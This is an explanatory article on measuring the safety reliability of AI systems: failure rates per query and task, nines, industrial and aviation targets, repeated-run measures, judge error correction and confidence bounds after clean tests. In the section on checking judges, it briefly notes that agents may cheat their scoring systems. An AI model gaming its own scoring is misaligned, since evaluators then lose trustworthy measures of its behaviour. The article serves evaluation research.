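# Measuring the safety reliability of AI systems: failure rates, version-to-version tracking and staged benchmarks

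## What a failure rate is and why small ones matter

The safety reliability of an AI system is its ability to consistently meet its safety requirements over a stated period and under stated conditions. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent in 99,999 conversations and explains it in the next one. Its failure rate on those conversations is one in 100,000. A test of a thousand such conversations would miss the problem 99 times out of 100, and a system with millions of users would fail this way every day.

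Anyone who measures safety reliability has to answer three questions: how low the failure rate is, whether it has fallen since the last version, and how low it should be before people give the next version more users or more freedom to act. Statistics can be used to answer the first two, within limits. The third is a choice about how much harm to accept, and older industries such as aviation have already set numerical limits.

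In its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a stated period and in stated conditions (*AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, 2023). The definition comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. A claim of reliability is therefore incomplete unless it includes the requirement, the period and the conditions. In the same vocabulary, a system is safe if it does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. A chatbot that gets train times wrong may be unreliable without being unsafe, and only failures to meet safety requirements matter here.

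### What counts as a failure

A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated safety requirement under a stated scoring rule. The person, program or model that applies the rule is called the judge. People can read a few hundred transcripts, but for larger tests evaluators often use another language model as the judge. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this to check AI agents (systems that act through software tools) against constraints such as "no destructive operations".

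The scoring rule can change the failure count a great deal. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that failure definitions should cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes. An unauthorised action would then be a failure even if the task came out right, and so would a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning. Stopping to ask a human would be a success when the system has noticed that its own reasoning is incomplete. An evaluator who looks only at final answers would probably score the badly reasoned answer as a success and the decision to ask a human as a failure. Evaluators using these two rules could report quite different failure rates from the same thousand transcripts, even if both counted correctly.

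How often a system fails is separate from the severity of its failures, which is how much harm they do. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives a mild and a severe example: one agent returns its results in the wrong format, and another deletes a production database. A plain count records each as one failure, with no difference in weight.

One way to combine frequency and severity is to multiply them. Rabanser and colleagues give each violation a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). The score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average weight. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, but few buyers would be indifferent between the two. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of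 their overall reliability score because averaging would let good behaviour elsewhere hide rare catastrophes. Reporting a separate failure rate for each class of severity is safer still.

### What the rate belongs to

People speak of the failure rate of a model, but a model alone does not have one. The rate also depends on the inputs. Call the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use its usage distribution, and let D(x) be the share of input x in that mix. Let q(x) be the probability that the system, given x, produces something that the judge counts as a failure. The failure rate is then the weighted sum

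p = Σ D(x) · q(x).

A hypothetical health assistant fails on one in 10,000 questions about drug doses and one in 10 million questions about anything else. If dose questions make up 1% of its traffic, its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.0001 + 0.99 × 0.0000001, or about 1.1 failures per million questions. If a hospital then adopts it and dose questions rise to 10% of traffic, the overall rate rises about ninefold, to about 10 per million, even though the model hasn't changed.

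The software around the model also affects the failure rate. A deployed system usually includes instructions from the developer, a store of documents to search, tools, filters and permissions. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and takes the wrong action on a machine, although no single component appears to have failed. Agents are subject to more such influences. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluations hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, mentions two: the design of the scaffolding (the program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools) and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed environment in which the test takes place).

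A version is one fixed configuration of all these parts. Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence supports a claim only for the exact configuration that evaluators measured, and that when the prompt, policy, model, tools or workflow change, someone has to document the change and retest whatever it affects. This is demanding for products that change every few weeks, but without retesting, evaluators would have to assume that the change made no difference.

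Most published rates come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a procedure for running them and a rule for scoring the results. A failure rate measured on a benchmark applies to that benchmark's mix of inputs, and it carries over to real use only to the extent that the inputs there have a similar mix. Benchmarks were also built mainly for another purpose. Princeton University researchers found that they measure accuracy almost exclusively. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

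### Per query, per task, per hour

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use. A count such as "twelve incidents in March" could describe an excellent system used a billion times or a dreadful one used a hundred times. Pan and colleagues complain that AI incident reports rarely record the amount of use, or exposure, which could be measured in miles for a car and in task-hours or tool calls for an agent. The choice of unit can make the same system look safe or alarming.

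Suppose a coding agent queries its underlying model 50 times per task and finishes four tasks an hour, and each query has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure.

- Per query, the failure rate is 0.000001, or one in a million.
- Per task, it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^50, which is very nearly 50 × 0.000001: one task in 20,000.
- Per hour, with 200 queries, it is about 0.0002: one failure in 5,000 hours of work.

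When the failure rate per query is small, multiplying it by the number of queries in a task gives an estimate of how often the task fails. This estimate is too high if failures cluster, so that one bad query tends to bring on others in the same task, or if later steps catch and reverse errors. It can also be too low, as with the maintenance assistant, where every step looks acceptable but the task still fails. An evaluator who cares about tasks should therefore score whole tasks where the budget allows.

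### Nines and the arithmetic of scale

Rates this small are awkward to read, and engineers often count them in nines. A system that behaves safely 99.9% of the time has three nines, and one that fails once in a million times has six. For a failure rate p, the number of nines is −log₁₀ p, so a rate of one in 2,000 is about 3.3 nines. The mathematician Terence Tao proposed the same scale for risks of all kinds in *Nines of safety* (2021). He warned that the number of nines falls as more people face the risk or face it for longer.

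As a rule of thumb, multiplying the number of queries by ten removes one nine of protection. A person who sends a thousand queries to a six-nines system, which fails on average once in a million queries, has about a one in a thousand chance of encountering a failure, or three nines of protection. The rule works while that chance is small, but breaks down at around a million queries, where a failure becomes more likely than not.

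If a system fails once per million queries and receives a million queries a day, the expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 per day. The actual number varies from day to day. The probability of a day with no failures is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, so the probability of at least one is 63%. Over a week, the probability of at least one is 99.9%.

| Failure rate per query | Nines | Expected failures per day at 1 million queries a day | Expected failures per day at 1 billion queries a day |
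|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 6 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 9 | 0.001 (one in about three years) | 1 |

Whether a given cell of this table is acceptable depends on how severe the failure is. A company may be able to tolerate a thousand rude replies a day among a billion, but not a thousand usable recipes for a nerve agent. A developer might want less than a 1% chance of producing even one such recipe in a year. At a million queries a day, this requires a failure rate below about 2.7 in 100 billion, or ten and a half nines. Counting failures in a test of a thousand queries, or even a million, cannot come close to showing a rate that low, even if none of them fails.

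### The targets of older industries

Other engineers have long worked with required failure rates. The broadest standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electronic safety systems such as emergency shut-downs and railway signalling. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, with SIL 4 the strictest. The testing company Intertek (2026) reproduces the limits:

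| Level | Rarely used functions: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Frequently or continuously used functions: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

There are two columns because an emergency valve may sit idle for years, and what matters is whether it works when needed. The "low demand" column applies only to functions that face at most one demand a year, according to *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High ...*, a help page from the control-equipment maker Omron. An AI system in steady use belongs in the hourly column. If the coding agent's failures were dangerous, its rate of 0.0002 per hour would be twenty times the loosest limit in that column. Yet its rate of one in a million per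 query looks better than SIL 4 if it is mistakenly compared with the low-demand column. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, omit the unit when they give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 10⁻⁵, which is the bottom of the low-demand band, not its upper limit.

A SIL is also "a property of a safety function", as the IEC (2022) stresses, so it would make little sense to call a language model "SIL 3". The level would apply to something narrower, such as a filter that must block one class of answers. In the IEC's own example, a hazard kills one person about every 10 years. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80, which is SIL 1 performance, reduces the frequency to one death about every 800 years but doesn't change the severity.

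In civil aviation, the required failure rate depends on how severe the failure is. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for makers of large aircraft, allows minor failure conditions to occur with a probability on the order of 10⁻³ per flight hour, major ones 10⁻⁵, and hazardous ones 10⁻⁷. For catastrophic conditions, which kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, the figure is 10⁻⁹ or less, which means at most one in a billion flight hours.

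The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to each failure condition separately, and it comes from a fairly rough calculation. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, assuming they were responsible for a tenth of all accidents. The objective became less than one, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Dividing that equally among an assumed 100 or so potentially fatal failure conditions on a large aircraft gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA does not treat this figure as an accident-rate goal or accept it as sufficient proof. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

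Aircraft engineers calculate such low failure rates from the failure rates of parts, because flying a prototype for a billion hours to measure them is impractical. They also rely on redundancy. If a system fails only when two parts fail together, and each part rarely fails, the system fails far less often than either part, provided that the failures are independent. The FAA warns that failures may not be independent in practice and expects specific studies of whether they are. A language model has no separable parts with known failure rates to multiply, and a second copy of the same model is a poor backup. Pan and colleagues point to recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would be invalid. For now, evidence about an AI system's failure rate has to come mainly from observing what the system does.

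## What reliability benchmarks count, and how scoring errors distort it

Evaluators usually run an AI system on a benchmark and report its average success, the share of tasks it gets right. Two agents that both average 90% can behave very differently. A "fixed" agent might always solve the same 90 tasks out of 100 and never solve the other ten, while an "erratic" agent might have a 90% chance of solving each task on every attempt. A company could find the ten tasks the fixed agent fails and give them to a person, but it could not do this with the erratic agent, which may fail any task on any attempt.

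A test that runs each task once cannot distinguish these agents. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only average success, often from a single run, and for rarely stating how many runs they used.

### Solved once or solved every time

An evaluator who runs each task several times can calculate two other measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged across tasks. It suits jobs such as writing code, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. Pass^k is closer to what an airline needs from an agent that handles refunds.

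If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

| Measure | Fixed agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | 0.99999999 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Outcome consistency, in the last row, is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the fraction of attempts in which the agent solves the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

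The same arithmetic works for safety if "success" means a run without a violation. Then 1 − pass^8 is the chance of at least one violation in eight attempts, which is 57% for the erratic agent and 10% for the fixed one. If users make each request only once, the two agents have the same failure rate and do the same amount of damage. But if someone repeats a request until the agent commits a violation, the erratic agent will eventually do so on every request, while the fixed agent will do so on only 10% of requests.

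Evaluators estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. For each task, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

Real agents tend to fall between the two imaginary ones. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt and 25% on all eight (pass^8), according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If it had a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would be 0.61^8, or about 2%. If it always solved the same 61% of tasks, pass^8 would be 61%. Evidently, it could solve some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

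An evaluator therefore can't calculate pass^8 by raising the average success rate to the eighth power. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when something the attempts share, such as task difficulty, makes the success rate p vary, pass^k is the average of p^k. This is never lower than the kth power of the average p. A large gap between the two is a warning not to treat repeated runs as independent draws from a single success rate.

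Some studies now report repeated success directly, as Pan and colleagues recommend. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the tasks an agent solves on every run from those it solves only sometimes. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by average success, so an agent that always solves the same tasks scores 1, even if it solves only a few.

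### Twelve measures of an agent

Repeating the same task under the same conditions reveals only one kind of unreliability. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and defined twelve measures of them. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

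| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average edit distance between runs' action sequences |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative spread in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
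| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², with success as 1 and failure as 0 |
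| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity weight of the tasks with violations |

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. If the fixed agent reports 90% confidence on every task, it is perfectly calibrated because it gets 90% of them right, but its confidence is useless for finding the ten tasks it will fail. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.01 for a task the agent solves and 0.81 for one it fails.

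The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is the average of outcome, action and resource consistency, so the two action measures together count for one third of it. Robustness is the average of its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier score alone.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average and treat any worsening in it as a breach of a hard constraint, whatever the other scores are. If safety were a fourth equal part of the average, an agent that did catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks but had perfect scores on the other three parts would still score 0.9975 out of 1.

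The score also leaves out accuracy, so that it measures something separate from capability. As a result, an agent that fails every task in the same way gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Some models became more consistent on harder questions, probably because they failed them every time. The formula also overstates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent's expected outcome consistency is 0.71 instead of 0.64, because chance makes the agent look more consistent on some tasks than it is.

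### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA (General AI Assistants), which call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database.

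The researchers ran every task five times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word, to zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded each instruction five ways, injected faults into a fifth of tool calls, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Most handled broken tools and changed formats well, but several lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the request.

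Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence scores separated solved tasks from failed ones no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company therefore can't rely on these agents to flag the cases that need a human.

The slow progress may be partly due to how the score is built. Two thirds of the robustness score comes from tool faults and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum and had little room to improve. The low consistency is harder to dismiss, since it appeared even with most of the deliberate randomness turned off.

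The safety results were more encouraging, as the newest leading models broke τ-bench's rules markedly less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. Most violations received low or moderate severity scores, partly because of how the researchers set the scale. GPT-4o, the judge, scored errors from 0 to 10. Its instructions defined 6 to 8 as "high", with exposure of personal data as an example, but the researchers counted scores from 5.5 to 8 as medium and gave them half weight.

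Running 26 tasks five times also produces only 130 runs, far too few to detect a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, that their choice of measures was partly subjective, and that a language model judged safety. They add that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

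They also argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability. They accept that an agent that never fails would be reliable, but say that current agents are far from that and that two with equal accuracy can still fail in very different ways.

### How the required success rate changes the result

The success rate an evaluator requires can change a result as much as the choice of model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete half the time.

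METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. An agent attempts more than a hundred software tasks, six times each. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

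In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's earlier set of tasks. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, so requiring the agent to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% made the tasks it could handle almost eleven times shorter.

The figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, are much higher. Gary Marcus gives its 50% horizon as 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were improving rapidly and "getting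 harder to measure". Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the uncertainty was already large for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Marcus objects that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR replies, in effect, that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown similarly, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. But a 99% horizon could grow just as fast and still be very short. If Opus 4.5's success rate followed a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length up to 99%, its published 50% and 80% horizons would imply a 99% horizon of about seven seconds.

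That number is not reliable enough to take literally. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Horizons measured on benchmark tasks may also not carry over to ordinary work. Naam estimates that models' 80% horizons on real research tasks are only about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 46% of two- to four-hour tasks.

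METR also has evidence on whether a real agent's results on a given task are fixed or erratic. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of these failures are unfinished or faulty code, so a time horizon measures capability. A safety requirement of five or six nines is far beyond what either horizon can test.

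### When the judge is wrong

When failures are rare, scoring errors can outnumber them. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 responses, so a million responses contain ten failures. The judge catches all ten but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless responses, or about 1,000. The apparent failure rate is then about one in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate, even though the judge is right 99.9% of the time.

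Statisticians have a correction for this, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags. Let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. (Many papers use specificity, which is 1 − f.) If the true failure rate is p, the share of all outputs that the judge flags is

r = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the corrected failure rate:

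p = (r − f) / (s − f).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses this form for failure rates, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. The corrected rate is unbiased if s and f are known, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). In practice, evaluators must estimate both from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labelled.

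*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how this works with a real judge. GPT-5.4 judged whether points from two reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 0.871 and its false-alarm rate 0.032.

If a safety judge with the same error rates flagged 10% of outputs, the corrected failure rate would be (0.10 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032), or about 8.1%. If it flagged only 3%, fewer than its estimated false alarms alone should produce, the formula would give an impossible rate of about −0.2%. The evaluator could then conclude only that failures were too rare for this judge to measure.

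### Why the correction fails for rare failures

In the example with a million responses, the correction with s = 1 and f = 0.001 converts 1,010 flags to almost exactly ten failures, the true number. But the number of false alarms varies by chance from one test to the next, typically by about 32 in either direction. That is about three times the number of real failures, so the estimate would be poor even if the evaluator knew the judge's error rates perfectly.

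A small error in f, the judge's false-positive rate, distorts the estimate more. If the evaluator assumes f is 0.1% when it is actually 0.11%, the judge flags about 1,110 responses per million, and the corrected estimate is 110 failures per million, eleven times the true rate. If f is actually 0.09%, the estimate is negative.

A larger calibration set would help, but it would have to be impractically large. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with a standard error of one in 100,000, people would have to label about ten million harmless outputs, ten times as many as the test contains. Even then, the standard error would be as large as the failure rate the evaluator hopes to measure.

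The correction also becomes unstable when s − f is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If a judge flags 20% of failures and 1% of harmless outputs, the evaluator divides by 0.19, which magnifies any error in the flag rate more than fivefold. The paper also considers an alternative called PPI++, which takes the failure rate among human-labelled outputs and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the test and calibration sets. PPI++ does little for very rare failures, because if one in 100,000 outputs is a failure, a random calibration set of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing any.

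The sensitivity and false-alarm rate also have to be the same on the test as on the calibration set. A new model that discusses dangerous topics more openly but still harmlessly might set off more false alarms than its predecessor. An evaluator who reused the old correction would mistake the extra false alarms for failures.

A judge that misses failures creates the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied language-model judges of agents that carry out customer transactions, and its judge recognised only about a fifth of failure patterns. In one batch it reported no failures. If the false-alarm rate is zero, the formula gives 0 / s, which is zero whether the judge catches 90% of failures or 1%. The paper concludes that without independent human data, a judge's 0% puts no limit on the true rate. If a judge catches a fifth of failures, a test in which it reports none provides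 only about as much evidence as a test with a fifth as many trials scored by a perfect judge.

### Wrong answer keys

Some benchmarks compare the result with a stored answer instead of using a language model as a judge. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the correct state, for example with the right flight changed. This makes the scoring repeatable, but its accuracy depends on the stored answer being right. It can also pass an agent that changed the right flight but skipped the identity check.

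The stored answers are often wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. If correct results on all 24 were scored as failures, a perfect agent would score 52% on the full set. *SEATauBench* uses later, corrected versions of the airline and retail tasks.

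Rabanser and colleagues found much higher accuracy on the clean subset than on the full set. Safety and predictability scores also improved for almost all agents, with calibration improving most. An agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. For this reason, Princeton University researchers advised NIST that grading errors can distort reliability measures more than accuracy. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is equally consistent if the key marks all five wrong.

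Wrong answer keys can also make a system look more reliable than it is. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) argue that widespread label errors hide real failures. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 answers are wrong and a model scores 97.5%. Researchers may blame all 25 apparent failures on bad labels and move on to a harder test, although at least five are real. Vendrow and colleagues corrected or removed faulty questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to make "platinum" versions. Leading models still failed some simple tasks on these, including elementary-school math word problems.

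### Checking the judge's work

The most practical remedy for false alarms is to have people read every response the judge flags, which is 1,010 responses in the million-response example. At two minutes each, this takes about 34 hours, compared with more than 33,000 hours to read all the responses. If the readers are accurate, they discard the 1,000 false alarms and keep the ten failures, and the evaluator no longer needs to know the false-alarm rate. METR does something similar when an agent may have cheated its scoring system. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

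Reading the flagged responses doesn't show which failures the judge missed, so people also have to audit some of the unflagged responses. A random audit works well if misses are common, but if ten failures remain among 999,000 unflagged responses, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any. Auditors can improve their chances of finding missed failures by concentrating on sensitive topics, responses that the judge nearly flagged, and responses where a different kind of judge disagrees.

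They can also plant known failures among the responses and count how many the judge catches. A hundred would give a useful estimate of the judge's sensitivity, but only to the kinds of failure they thought to plant. The judge in *Catching One in Five* missed most patterns of failure, and a test with planted failures would have revealed this only if it had included those patterns.

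## What a test without failures shows

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 independent test queries and an accurate judge finds no failures. The observed failure rate is zero, but the system may still fail on other queries. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of completing the same test without a failure. The evaluator can therefore work out only an upper limit on the failure rate from a test without failures.

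### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, the exact bound is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the exact bound is 0.299% and the approximation is 0.3%, but after ten they are 26% and 30%.

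The rule comes from medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). A surgeon who has had no such complications in 50 operations can't rule out a rate as high as about 6%.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. It is easy to misread it as the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. If 20 companies each tested a system that fails three times in 1,000, about one of them would see no failures in 1,000 trials and could publish that result in good faith.

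| Nines | Failure rate | Clean trials needed, 95% confidence | Clean trials needed, 99% confidence | Trials needed if one fails, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | about 474,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | about 4.74 million |

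Each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate. The hypothetical developer who wanted less than a 1% chance of its product giving out even one nerve-agent recipe in a year, at a million queries a day, would need about 110 billion trials without a failure, or about 300 years of the product's traffic.

The last column gives the cost of a single failure. The bound is now the value of p at which the chance of seeing no more than one failure is 5%:

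(1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

With one failure in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so one failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%. To claim 99.9% reliability despite one failure, the evaluator needs about 4,740 trials and has to choose that number in advance. If the evaluator plans 2,995 trials and extends the test to 4,740 only after seeing one failure, the confidence drops to about 92%, because a system that is less than 99.9% reliable gets two chances to pass.

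### The chance of another clean run

People who use a system want to know what it will do next, but a confidence bound does not give them a probability for that. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, therefore preferred a Bayesian calculation. This starts from a prior, the beliefs held about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

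Suppose that before the test every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is

∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If m equals n, this is almost exactly one half. A system that has answered 1,000 queries without a failure has about an even chance of answering the next 1,000 without one, and about a 0.1% chance of getting through the next million. Littlewood and Strigini derived the same result for software that runs continuously: after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t₀ hours without one is 50%.

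They admitted that this uniform prior is unrealistic. It treats a program that fails on half its inputs as being as plausible as a nearly perfect one, though few developers would submit such a faulty program for testing. But other priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. The uniform prior gives almost the same 95% bound as the rule of three, while the Jeffreys prior, also a common choice, lowers it to about 1.9/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such priors can give conflicting advice when nobody has seen a failure, and recommends using whatever real information is available.

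Information from before the test could help a great deal, but it would have to be very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone needs a program with an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. If the program passes without failing and they then believe it meets the requirement, they must have believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raised their estimate only from 46% to 50%, so nearly all of their confidence comes from what they already believed.

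### Why very low rates are out of reach

Civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failure conditions is one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, with a uniform prior, engineers would need to observe a billion hours of operation without failure, or about 114,000 years, before they could give even odds that the system would run another billion hours without failure. They acknowledged that the choice of prior is debatable, but no choice removes the gap of several orders of magnitude between the hours engineers can test and the hours they would need.

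Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly. Testers of a command and control system had to run it for 6,380 units of time to raise the average time between failures to 289 units, and for 74,364 units to raise it to 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first and the rest are increasingly hard to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the program for a long time again.

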